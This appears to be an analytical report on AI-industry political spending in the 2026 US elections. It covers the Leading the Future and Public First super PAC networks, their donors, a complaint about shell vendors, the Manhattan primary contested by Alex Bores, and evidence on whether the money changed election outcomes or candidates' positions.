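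The network also has a non-profit, Build American AI, which received $5 million from the main super PAC in 2025. A non-profit can run "issue ads" that name a candidate and criticize their record on AI. According to NOTUS, if the ads avoid phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat," the group generally has to report only its total income to the IRS, once a year. Stricter rules apply to broadcast ads shortly before an election. Campaign Legal Center (2026), a watchdog group, cited a WIRED report that Build American AI was also paying lifestyle influencers to promote the American AI industry.

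Leading the Future has announced much larger totals than its filings show. It said it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but the main super PAC reported only $50.3 million to the FEC. Some of the difference may have gone to Build American AI. The network said it had $70 million in cash at the end of the year. Its three super PACs at the time held about $50 million of that, which leaves about $20 million for its other groups. The announced total may also have included pledges that were paid later. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave $12.5 million in August 2025 and another $12.5 million in February 2026.

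The network says it chooses candidates for their commitment to a national framework for AI regulation, which in practice means federal pre-emption. Many of the candidates it chose were incumbents. Think Big supported 16 Democrats, 11 of them sitting House members, according to the spending listed on Transformer's *Think Big* page. For the general election, the network chose mostly safe seats. Advertising for candidates who will win anyway may earn the goodwill of members who will vote on AI bills, as a corporate PAC's gift to an incumbent may, but it does little to change who sits in Congress.

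Leading the Future's largest expense was the $8.2 million campaign against Alex Bores, followed by about $5.2 million in support of Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. It also spends on state politics. It gave $3 million to a Florida committee in early 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, and WYSU (2026) reported that the network had funded a PAC supporting Byron Donalds for governor there.

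### Public First

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, started the Public First network to oppose Leading the Future, which had launched a few months earlier. They lead the network's party arms, Jobs and Democracy PAC, which spends mainly on Democrats, and Defending Our Values PAC, which spends mainly on Republicans.

By the end of September 2026, the non-profit Public First Action had given about $24.3 million to the network's three super PACs, or 82% of what they had raised from outside donors and the non-profit combined. These figures come from three pages of Transformer's tracker: *Jobs and Democracy PAC*, *Defending Our Values PAC* and *Public First*.

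Public First supports candidates of both parties who favor AI regulation. It spent $15 million on Bores. Apart from that, it spent $7 million supporting Republicans and $2.9 million supporting Democrats. Republicans led the attempt to override state AI laws in 2025, so a group that wants to protect those laws has good reason to look for Republican allies. Public First also spent $1.4 million opposing three Republicans. In one Florida district, it paid for ads supporting Scott Singer and ads opposing his rival, Daniel Franzese.

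Anthropic gave the non-profit Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. The company said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others developed AI policy, and that groups opposing regulation had already received vast sums. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the non-profit from using its money on elections. The group could still spend it on lobbying, research and advertising about issues.

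Public First Action could easily have kept to those terms. It said it had raised $80 million by the end of June (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). By then Anthropic had made only its first gift, so about $60 million had come from other donors, more than twice what the non-profit later passed to its super PACs.

The restriction may still make little practical difference. Suppose a non-profit has $20 million from other donors and plans to spend half on lobbying and half on elections. If a company gives it $10 million for lobbying only, the non-profit can move the $10 million it had planned to spend on lobbying to elections without violating the restriction. Public First Action does not publish its budget, so it is unknown whether it did this.

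### Meta and two newer entrants

Meta has its own committees, which concentrate on state politics. The Reform Compass' *Paying for Power* counted more than $65 million across four of them: Forge the Future, which works on state races in Texas; Making Our Tomorrow, which works in Illinois; the American Technology Excellence Project; and Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California.

Most of that money was still unspent in June 2026. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an anonymous tracker, listed $1.9 million in spending by Meta's committees and described the last two, with $45 million and $20 million, as dormant.

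Innovation Council Action became active in March 2026 with a claimed $100 million to promote President Trump's AI agenda. Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, runs the group, and the Trump adviser David Sacks endorsed it. The group planned to score legislators on their support for that agenda and use the scores to decide whom to back or oppose.

Almost three months later, Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* found no record of election spending by the group. One of the group's directors had filed to dissolve the non-profit in April, then reversed the filing 11 minutes later. The next day the same director filed to close a PAC with a similar name. A spokesperson said earlier reporting on the group's spending and structure was still accurate and had never depended on that PAC. The group's YouTube video about American AI had 15 views, though the group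 could have paid for issue campaigns that do not appear in election records.

Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire, joined the fight over Bores's candidacy around the start of May, according to a New York Times article cited by Campaign Legal Center. Larsen probably supported Bores, since all of the $8.2 million that Citation Needed's tracker lists as spent against Bores came from Think Big.

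### How much they raised and spent

The table combines the latest available figures. For the first two rows, spending means independent expenditures in federal races, counted to early December 2026.

| Group | Raised | Spent |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future's super PACs | $75.9 million | $37.6 million |
| Public First's super PACs | $29.7 million by September 30 | $26.4 million |
| Public First Action | $80 million by June 30, by its own account, then $20 million from Anthropic | $24.3 million passed to its super PACs by September 30 |
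| Build American AI | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Meta's committees | More than $65 million by June | $1.9 million by June |
| Innovation Council Action | $100 million, by its own account | No election spending found by June |

The first two totals leave out transfers between super PACs in the same network. Citation Needed gives $80.8 million for Leading the Future, but this appears to count $5 million twice, once when the main super PAC received it and again when Think Big did. Public First's three super PACs together reported receiving $34.1 million, about $4.4 million of it from one another.

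According to FEC filings, Leading the Future raised more than twice as much as its rival. The gap is much smaller if Public First Action's own total is right, but Leading the Future also claims to have raised more than it has disclosed. Its announced total was over $140 million by April.

AI super PACs spent $79 million on congressional races, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The two networks account for about 80% of this, and smaller committees such as Dream NYC spent most of the rest. Stan also reported that Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million. That leaves around $18 million that it neither kept nor spent on federal election advertising. Its non-profit and the Florida committee received at least $8 million of this. Think Big spent at least another $4.3 million on things other than independent expenditures.

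### Who supplied the money

| Source | Leading the Future's super PACs | Public First's super PACs |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | $50.8 million (67%) | None listed |
| Executives and their spouses | $25 million (33%) | $1 million (3%) |
| Other technology employees | None listed | $2.7 million (9%) |
| Companies | $100,000 (under 1%) | None listed |
| The network's own non-profit | None listed | $24.3 million (82%) |
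| Other or unlisted donors | None listed | $1.7 million (6%) |

Andreessen and Horowitz gave almost two-thirds of Leading the Future's money, and Greg and Anna Brockman gave nearly all the rest, according to Transformer's *Leading the Future* page. The investor Ron Conway gave $500,000, and a company linked to Joe Lonsdale gave $250,000, counted in the table as an investor's gift. The only other company to donate was Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine.

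On the other side, Dario Amodei is the only executive listed. The largest source, Public First Action, is the least transparent. Some of the $24.3 million it gave may have come from engineers, as Carson's comments about its donors suggest, so employees' true share of the network's money could be well above 9%.

Companies look like minor donors in the table only because they gave elsewhere. Anthropic gave $40 million and Meta gave $65 million, together twice what investors gave Leading the Future. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts the industry's total at more than $180 million from companies, executives and investors. It lists OpenAI as a donor, but OpenAI says it has not given to super PACs or candidates.

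Employees may have affected the totals more by discouraging a donation than by making their own. The Brockmans had been expected to give Leading the Future another $25 million, but Greg Brockman told OpenAI's staff that he had no plans to do so and called the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation to an AI super PAC*). *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely 2026) attributes the decision to pressure from employees, citing internal Slack messages.

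If Lovely is right, OpenAI's staff cost the network about nine times as much money as all technology employees are known to have given Public First's super PACs. But Brockman had other reasons to stop. The campaign against Bores had brought OpenAI months of bad publicity, and later in October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### The plan borrowed from Fairshake

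Leading the Future copied its strategy from Fairshake, a super PAC network that the cryptocurrency industry used in the 2024 elections. *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025) described the resemblance as soon as the AI network launched. Like Leading the Future, Fairshake has a lead super PAC, an arm for each party and a non-profit. The two networks share a strategist, and Andreessen Horowitz has funded both.

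The plan starts with a reserve too large for politicians to ignore. By mid-2026 Fairshake had raised $204.3 million for the cycle and spent only $58.1 million, according to Citation Needed. Unspent money can be useful because legislators do not know which of them it will be used against. If 20 legislators are thinking of sponsoring a bill and a super PAC can afford to attack four of them, each faces a one-in-five chance of being a target. If half of them drop the idea, the chance for each of the others doubles to two in five, which may persuade more to give up, even though the super PAC has not yet bought any advertisements.

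The network has to punish someone to make the threat believable. It also supports friendly candidates in both parties, so it has allies whichever party wins. The table shows how closely Leading the Future's spending matched Fairshake's.

| Use of the money | Fairshake, by mid-2026 | Leading the Future, full cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting Republicans | 46% | 50% |
| Supporting Democrats | 31% | 28% |
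| Opposing Democrats | 23% | 22% |
| Opposing Republicans | 0% | 0% |

Leading the Future devoted 22% of its spending to opposing Democrats, and essentially all of that went to opposing Bores. The network made an example of him and did not attack any other candidate in a federal race. The $75.9 million it raised could have paid for nine such campaigns at $8.2 million each.

The strategy is harder to use on AI than on cryptocurrency. Few voters have strong opinions about regulating cryptocurrency, but many have opinions about AI. Carson told NOTUS that Leading the Future would fail because "you can't just hope to co-opt a complacent public on it." Opponents of the AI industry's favored policies also have their own network. Bores lost, but Public First spent almost twice as much supporting him as Leading the Future spent attacking him. Legislators might reasonably conclude that sponsoring an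 AI bill attracts wealthy supporters as well as wealthy opponents.

The networks' overlap also makes it difficult to tell why a candidate received support. Fairshake's Republican arm and American Mission both spent in 15 races, and Citation Needed found that they supported the same candidate every time. If one of those candidates later votes for federal pre-emption, researchers cannot use the records to separate the influence of the AI money from that of the cryptocurrency money.

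### The complaint about Delaware companies

In May 2026, Campaign Legal Center filed an FEC complaint against Think Big and American Mission. The complaint concerns the businesses that the super PACs pay, not hidden donors. Think Big had reported paying almost 97% of its money to Lantern Production Consultants LLC, and American Mission had paid about 94% of its money to Summit Ridge Media Group LLC. Together, the two firms had received more than $10.5 million.

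Both firms were formed in Delaware on October 30, 2025, shortly before the super PACs started buying ads. Both used mail centers in Nevada as their addresses, and neither had a website. Summit Ridge's only other known client was Leading the Future's Florida committee. Yet American Mission reported paying the firm for television production, text messages, consulting, website services and banking fees. The complaint argues that the firms merely passed the money to established vendors whose names the public should be able to see.

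A super PAC may hire a real contractor that uses subcontractors. But if the firm it pays is only a shell, the law requires the super PAC to name the businesses that do the work, according to Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending*. The group suggests that the vendors wanted to avoid publicity, or feared that politicians would object if they worked for a network that helps both parties. The dates, addresses and lack of other clients are good grounds for an investigation, though they do not prove that the firms did no work of their own.

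The sum has since grown to more than $30 million. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) attributes that figure to an October investigation by The Intercept and adds that Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment. The FEC still has too few commissioners to rule on the complaint.

The complaint appears to count the same $50 million twice. It lists $25 million each from Andreessen and Horowitz and another $50 million from their firm, but the donor lists on both public trackers show only $50 million from the three combined.

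### Founders' gifts to parties and candidates

Some AI founders have given far more to ordinary partisan causes than to AI committees. Elon Musk, who owns the AI developer xAI through SpaceX, gave at least $276 million to help Republicans between July and mid-October 2026, according to Shultz. That is more than three times what all the AI super PACs spent on congressional races. A significant part went to a super PAC supporting Ken Paxton, the Republican Senate candidate in Texas. Brockman gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., Trump's main super PAC, according to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026).

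Tom Brown of Anthropic made much smaller gifts to Republicans, but they were a clearer change, since his first recorded gift was $35 to Bernie Sanders in 2016. His wife, Michelle Valentine, began making maximum gifts to Republican candidates in April 2026, while Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court.

These donations are weak evidence of what the founders want from AI policy. A gift to a party also supports its positions on other issues, such as taxes and immigration, and a business owner may give to stay on good terms with the government. Brockman and Brown both gave to Republican causes, although Brockman funds the main network against stricter AI rules and Brown's company funds its rival. Supporting Trump does not guarantee agreement with the White House on AI spending either. Andreessen and Brockman have both funded Trump, but the White House was unhappy with the donations to Leading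 the Future, which also helps Democrats.

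## Whether the spending changed who won

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, and many of the candidates they supported won. Most of those candidates were running in seats their party was almost certain to hold, so their victories are poor evidence that the advertising worked. Competitive races are better evidence, especially a Democratic primary in Manhattan where the two AI networks spent heavily on opposite sides.

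### Why win rates are misleading

Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network whose strategy Leading the Future copied, said it had backed the winner in 86 of the 93 races it entered in 2026, or about 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, separated the races Fairshake's candidates were favored to win from the competitive ones. Her count differs from Fairshake's by one race.

| Type of race | Entered | Won | Win rate |
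|---|---|---|---|
| Fairshake's candidate was favored | 74 | 74 | 100% |
| Competitive | 18 | 10 | 56% |
| All | 92 | 84 | 91% |

Nearly all of the 74 favorites would probably have won without Fairshake's help. If the network had bought a few ads in another 100 safe races, its overall win rate would have risen to 96% even if those ads hadn't changed any results.

The 56% win rate (10 of 18 races) is also hard to interpret. Choosing sides by coin toss in 18 even contests would produce between 5 and 13 wins about 97% of the time, so 10 wins is compatible with ads that helped, did nothing or did harm. If spending raised a candidate's chance in a close race from 50% to 55%, a researcher would need nearly 800 such races to have a good chance of detecting it.

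Donors' choice of races can also make their money look useless, because they send the largest sums to races they are afraid of losing. The cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million trying to keep the Democrat Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate in Ohio, and he won. About half of the $154.5 million that Fairshake spent supported losing candidates, but those losses don't show that the money had no effect.

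AI and cryptocurrency super PACs look more successful when measured by races than by dollars. On election night, White's *Election results* page covered the earlier primaries for 88 seats in which these groups had spent money. They got the result they wanted in 80 (91%), but only 72% of their money was spent on the winning side.

### What research shows about campaign spending

Researchers try to avoid the selection problem by comparing similar contests or letting chance decide who sees an ad. *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending on Election Outcomes in the U.S. House* (Levitt, 1994) compared elections in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once. The candidates and the district were much the same each time, so the candidates' strengths could explain little of the change in the vote. An extra $100,000 in 1990 dollars, about $250,000 today,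 gained a candidate only about 0.3 percentage points of the vote.

In early 2006 the Texas governor, Rick Perry, let political scientists choose at random where and when his television ads would start. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011) found that a week of heavy advertising raised his support by roughly five percentage points, but the effect had mostly disappeared a week later.

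A single ad has a much smaller effect. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) ran 59 experiments, mostly with ads from the 2016 presidential race, for *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver*. Watching one ad changed people's ratings of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale and their voting intentions by less than one percentage point.

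Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*. Their best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on which candidate people choose in a general election was zero. Most of the experiments tested mail, phone calls and home visits, so the estimate is less certain for television. However, Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022), in *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, found that television advertising affected election results, with much larger effects in races below the presidential level.

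Kalla and Broockman found that campaigns could persuade voters in primaries. In a general election, most people vote for their usual party regardless of the ads, but primary candidates all belong to the same party and many are unknown. Turnout is also lower, so each dollar can reach a larger share of the people who will vote. In the Manhattan primary, AI super PACs spent about $250 for every vote cast.

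The cryptocurrency groups' results in 2026 are consistent with spending having a larger effect in primaries than in general elections. About 64% of the money they spent in competitive primaries and runoffs supported winners, while Fairshake's candidates lost in three of its four competitive general elections. But all three losing candidates were Republicans in a bad year for the party, which may explain some of the difference.

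### The Democratic primary in Manhattan

Representative Jerry Nadler's retirement left New York's 12th District seat open. The district is one of the wealthiest and most Democratic in the country, so the winner of the Democratic primary on June 23, 2026, was almost certain to go to Congress. Alex Bores's main opponents were Micah Lasher, a fellow state legislator who had supported the RAISE Act; Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President John F. Kennedy; and George Conway, a lawyer known for criticizing Trump.

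Published totals for the spending range from $21 million to more than $40 million because they cover different groups. Sledge counted $21.3 million from Leading the Future and Public First alone. Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026) included other committees that favored AI regulation, and reported $19 million for Bores and $8 million against him. The largest figure, from Sataua's *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (2026), covers all outside money in the race, including $10 million from former mayor Michael Bloomberg to help Lasher.

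Sataua's figures for the two main networks, $8.1 million and about $15 million, add up to roughly $23 million, which is about $1.8 million more than Sledge's total. Late or corrected filings could explain the difference.

The attacks came first. The table combines figures from Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026), Transformer, the Associated Press and Rogelberg. The final figure for the attacks comes from Citation Needed. The first two rows cover only the two main networks.

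| Date | Spent against Bores | Spent for Bores |
|---|---|---|
| February 19 | $1.1 million | $450,000 |
| Early March | $1.95 million | $602,000 |
| Early June | $4.2 million | $5.5 million |
| June 17 | $7.6 million | More than $10 million |
| Final | $8.2 million | $19 million |

About 70% of the money for Bores, and half of the money against him, was spent in the last three weeks. If the effects of television ads fade within days, as they did in Texas, that was a sensible time to spend it.

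AI companies' employees gave Bores far less than super PACs spent to help him. In early June, Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* listed $356,550 in direct donations from staff at Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta. That is about a tenth of the $3.65 million his campaign had raised by June 3, and less than 2% of what super PACs eventually spent to help him. Later counts put the employees' total at roughly $464,000. Campaign money did not guarantee votes in this race, as Conway's campaign raised the most, $6.6 million, and he finished fifth.

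### Polls and result

In March the two networks published polls with conflicting evidence on whether the attacks were working. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race* reported that Public First's poll had Bores narrowly in first place, while Leading the Future's had him third with 11%. The table gives percentages, and the polls also include undecided voters.

| Date | Pollster or sponsor | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg | Conway |
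|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early February | Schoen Cooperman | 9 | 8 | 23 | 16 |
| Late February | Leading the Future | 11 | 6 | 23 | 13 |
| Late February | Public First | 20 | 19 | 18 | 13 |
| Mid-March | Hart Research | 19 | 14 | 22 | 10 |
| Mid-April | Honan Strategy Group | 19 | 28 | 20 | 9 |
| Early May | Hart Research | 21 | 20 | 17 | 10 |
| Mid-May | Emerson College | 20 | 22 | 11 | 10 |
| June 23 | Result | 35 | 39 | 11 | 6 |

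The two networks' polls were taken within days of each other but differ by nine points for Bores and 13 for Lasher. Bores's support appears to have nearly doubled by Emerson's May poll if the starting point is Leading the Future's February poll, but appears unchanged if it is Public First's. Comparing polls by the same firm is safer. Between Hart Research's two polls, Bores gained two points and Lasher six, both small enough to be sampling error.

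Likely voters aged 50 and over preferred Lasher to Bores by 32% to 21% in a poll commissioned in late May by AARP (2026), a group representing older Americans. On election day, Bores did best in the younger parts of the district. Lasher easily won the Upper West Side and did unexpectedly well on the Upper East Side.

Lasher received 41,940 votes to Bores's 37,637, a margin of four percentage points. An Emerson College poll in mid-May had found 1.10 Lasher supporters for every Bores supporter, and the final ratio was 1.11. After early June, AI super PACs spent about $13.5 million for Bores and $4 million against him, with no visible effect on his position relative to Lasher. But the poll's margin of error was nearly five points, so it could have missed a real gain. Bloomberg's money may also have offset some of Public First's.

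### How each side explained it

Leading the Future did not publicly celebrate the result. Its co-leader, Josh Vlasto, said the network would keep supporting candidates who favor a national framework, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Before the vote, he had argued that Anthropic and its allies were trying to buy the seat for Bores.

Supporters of regulation argued that the attacks had backfired. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash took him "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat." Bores also thought the money had drawn attention to AI, according to Bot Mutiny. In his concession speech, he said his campaign had "made a mark that won't soon be forgotten" (City & State, 2026).

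A week before the vote, Public First's co-founder Brad Carson said that Lasher was also "very good on AI issues" and added, "We win either way" (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, *OpenAI's backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator*, 2026). If Carson believed this, it is unclear why his network spent $15 million on the race. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that Public First wanted to be able to say it had elected a champion of AI regulation. In his victory speech, Lasher told both companies that he would not be taking his cues from either of them.

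### Whether the AI money decided the race

A weakness in Calvin's argument is that Bores, who rose from single digits in some polls, wasn't the only candidate to gain. Lasher had 8% in early February and finished with 39%, though no AI group spent heavily to elect or defeat him. A third of voters were undecided in February, and both candidates were likely to gain as the race narrowed to the two of them. The attacks may have made Bores better known and helped him become one of the two, but his rise alone doesn't prove it.

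Bores's defeat also does not prove that the attacks worked. Lasher had the support of Nadler, Governor Kathy Hochul and Bloomberg, and prediction markets already had him well ahead in March. On the day Bores entered the race, Eric Neyman gave him only a 20% chance of winning.

Neyman first estimated that a $3,500 donation would gain 12 votes, and later that it would gain five. With Neyman's discount for super PAC money, a super PAC would spend between roughly $1,200 and $2,800 per vote. These figures allow a rough calculation of how many votes Bores might have lost to the attacks.

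| | At $1,200 a vote | At $2,800 a vote |
|---|---|---|
| Votes lost to $8.2 million in attacks | 6,800 | 2,900 |
| Votes gained from $19 million in support | 15,800 | 6,800 |
| Net gain for Bores | 9,000 | 3,900 |

Lasher won by 4,303 votes, a margin between the two estimates of how many votes Bores lost to the attacks. If Leading the Future had stayed out and everyone else had spent the same, Bores would have won at the lower price per vote but still lost at the higher one. Neither price is reliable for sums this large, since the tenth ad a voter sees is probably less persuasive than the first.

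Without the attacks, though, much of the $19 million would probably have gone elsewhere, and Bores might have been worse off. Chris Larsen, who pledged $3.5 million to help Bores, said he got involved because of threats to make examples of candidates who wanted regulation. Public First was founded to oppose Leading the Future.

The groups that favored AI regulation together spent more than twice as much as Leading the Future, but Bores still lost. He came close despite $8.2 million in attacks, with other groups paying for a response. This race doesn't show what the same attacks would do to a legislator without wealthy allies.

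### Other primaries

In Texas, Leading the Future's Republican arm spent about $372,000 on an ad for Chris Gober, who won the Republican nomination for a House seat in March, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). In North Carolina, it spent $509,000 supporting Laurie Buckhout, who won a Republican primary. There is no good estimate of how either candidate would have done without the ads.

Leading the Future failed more clearly in Illinois, where its Democratic arm spent more than $1 million to help Jesse Jackson Jr., a former congressman who had pleaded guilty in a fraud case. Public First's Democratic arm spent about $1 million against him, and Donna Miller, a county commissioner, won. Brown (2026) also reported in *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois's Democratic primaries* that Fairshake spent more than $800,000 against Robert Peters, another of Miller's rivals.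 Public First and Fairshake could each claim the result as a victory, but voters may have rejected Jackson because of his conviction.

Elsewhere in Illinois, Fairshake spent more than $10 million against Juliana Stratton, who won the Democratic nomination for the Senate, and nearly $2.5 million against La Shawn Ford, who won a House primary. Ford had supported state laws on AI and cryptocurrency. If ads reliably decided low-turnout primaries, at least one of the two candidates should have lost.

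Supporters of AI regulation had their best result in Colorado, where Manny Rutinel won the Democratic primary for the 8th District. Larsen's super PAC, You Can Push Back, spent $977,000 to help him, and employees at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta gave him about $287,000 directly. Few voters knew the candidates, so the money may well have helped, but this one victory is no more conclusive than Bores's defeat.

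Incumbents usually win primaries easily, so the networks' spending on them is weak evidence of influence. The New Jersey Globe reported that Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent $649,899 on ads and mailers for Representative Rob Menendez of New Jersey, who was already in his second term. The Globe noted that the group enters both close contests and ones where one candidate is heavily favored.

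Donations can have a small effect compared with other events, as in Scott Wiener's race in San Francisco. Employees of the same four companies gave him about $409,000. If each dollar had the effect Neyman first estimated for donations to Bores, with no added effect for giving early, the donations would have raised Wiener's chance of winning by about two percentage points. Neyman thought Nancy Pelosi's retirement would raise it by 35 points.

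### The November results

The AI networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries and much less in the fall. By October 26, 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections, according to Sledge. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general-election races and still had $34 million in cash. It eventually spent about $10 million on those races, mostly for safe seats, Stan reported.

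Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen told Sledge that AI companies had underestimated how much the public disliked data centers. The networks also had practical reasons to hold back. Advertising is probably less effective in a general election, and backing candidates in safe seats helps the networks protect their win rates.

The competitive general election they spent the most on was the South Carolina Senate race. Two Leading the Future super PACs spent $4.8 million, or about $5.2 million by a later count, to support the Republican, Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called Graham "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points.

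The table combines Sataua's results with those from White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group outside the two main networks. The groups spent some of the money in primaries, including everything Leading the Future spent on Buckhout and everything Public First spent on Rhett Marques.

| Race | AI money | Winner |
|---|---|---|
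| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Annie Andrews (D), 51.1% to 46.7% |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts, 50.3% to 43.7% |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Abdul El-Sayed (D) |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Troy Jackson (D) |
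| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R) | Josh Turek (D) |
| Kansas Senate | AI groups: $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R) | Adam Hamilton (D) |
| Alabama 2 | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) | Shomari Figures (D) |
| Colorado 8 | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Manny Rutinel (D) |
| Florida 25 | Leading the Future: $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D); Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz, 51.5% to 46.4% |
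| Montana 1 | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Sam Forstag (D), 51.5% to 45.7% when Flint conceded |
| North Carolina 1 | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R); Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her | Don Davis (D), about 50.1% to 46.8% |

White found that AI and cryptocurrency groups together had lost nine of the first 12 competitive races decided, with $74.7 million spent on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. About $64 million of the losing total was cryptocurrency money spent on the Ohio Senate race, so the totals are a poor measure of how the AI groups did.

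Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts," according to Stan. Its own record in the table is mixed. It helped defeat Evans and supported Ricketts, but Singer and Marques, who together received $1.8 million, both lost. Public First also played little part in Ricketts's victory in Nebraska, where it spent $274,000 and Fairshake spent $13.5 million against his opponent, the independent Dan Osborn.

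### The swing to the Democrats

The candidates' parties explain every result in the table more simply than AI spending does. Party was enough to predict the winners, and knowing which AI network had supported each candidate did not improve the prediction. In all ten contests with a Democratic winner, the Democrat defeated a Republican, whether AI money had favored the winner, the loser or both. The exception is Nebraska, where Ricketts's main opponent was an independent.

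The Democrats won control of Congress, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). Compared with 2024, their share of the House vote rose by 11 percentage points in New Jersey, 6.5 in New Mexico and almost five in New Hampshire. A five-point gain at the other party's expense changes the margin by ten points, and Graham, Flint, Singer and Buckhout all lost by less than six.

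Wealthy donors with no particular interest in AI policy also did badly that night. Gioino reported in *'This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'* (2026) that Elon Musk's candidate lost in Texas and that the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson lost their own races. The national mood explains losses across so many kinds of donor better than anything the AI groups did.

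Hostility to AI may have added to that mood. Chow argues that anger over data centers helped the Democrats, and on the same day voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. But it was probably a small part of a national swing. Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, found earlier in the year that AI was rising in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th of 39, according to Rogelberg. In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone.

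South Carolina is the place where AI money is most likely to have hurt the candidate it was meant to help, because Andrews campaigned partly on Graham's links to data centers. One way to check is to compare Graham's vote in each county with the votes for other Republicans on the same ballot who received no AI money. If Graham did several points worse than they did, particularly near proposed data centers, the attack probably reduced her vote. If she did about as well, the swing to the Democrats would be enough to explain her defeat.

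## Whether the spending changed what candidates say about AI

Even when election spending doesn't change who wins, it can affect AI policy by changing what candidates are willing to say. There is little sign that candidates who wanted AI rules stopped saying so in 2026. The spending gave some candidates a new line of attack, although anger over data centers would probably have given them one anyway.

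### Three ways money could change a position

A network can support candidates who already agree with it, but this changes what Congress hears only if some of them would otherwise have lost. It can attack one candidate so that others keep quiet. The spending can also backfire by making opposing the industry a better way to win votes.

| Route | What would show it | What could look the same |
|---|---|---|
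| Selection | Statements from before the support, and wins that depended on the money | Candidates who adopt a view in order to qualify for support |
| Threat | Candidates who stop mentioning AI rules after an attack on someone else | Candidates who move on to issues that voters care about more |
| Backlash | Candidates who start to criticize AI money, mainly where the networks spend | Anger over data centers, jobs or AI itself |

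The best evidence suggests that super PACs chose candidates based on positions they already held. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, and Manny Rutinel had co-sponsored Colorado's AI law, before any super PAC spent money on them. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White 2026) found that the major AI and cryptocurrency networks backed no underdogs, and that in safe contests they were "buying (or rewarding) loyalty." A reward may encourage a politician to stay loyal, but it doesn't explain how they came to hold the position.

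Threats are much harder to detect, because bills that nervous legislators never introduce go unreported. Observers think the networks intend to send a warning. Adam Kovacevich, the trade group head, told Rogelberg that the spending was partly "about sending a signal to other politicians." Molly White told Michigan Public that whichever side won would use its victories as "sort of a threat towards other candidates."

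That describes the networks' aims but doesn't show how other candidates responded. Researchers could check by comparing candidates' websites from October 2025, before Leading the Future named Bores as a target, with their websites after he lost. If the candidates who dropped promises of AI rules were mainly those vulnerable to a well-funded attack, fear of such an attack would be the most likely explanation.

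### Candidates before and after

| Candidate | Money or pressure | Earlier position | Later position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores (D), New York | Leading the Future named him a target in November 2025 | Sponsored the RAISE Act | Still campaigning for AI rules in June 2026 |
| Micah Lasher (D), New York | No large AI spending for or against him | Co-sponsored the RAISE Act | Pledged similar rules on June 23, 2026 |
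| Doug Fiefia (R), Utah | The White House pressed him in early 2026 to drop a bill | Sponsored an AI transparency bill | Said in June 2026 that he would continue |
| Byron Donalds (R), Florida | Leading the Future pledged $5 million to support him | Unclear | Had announced a bill to regulate data centers by August 2026 |

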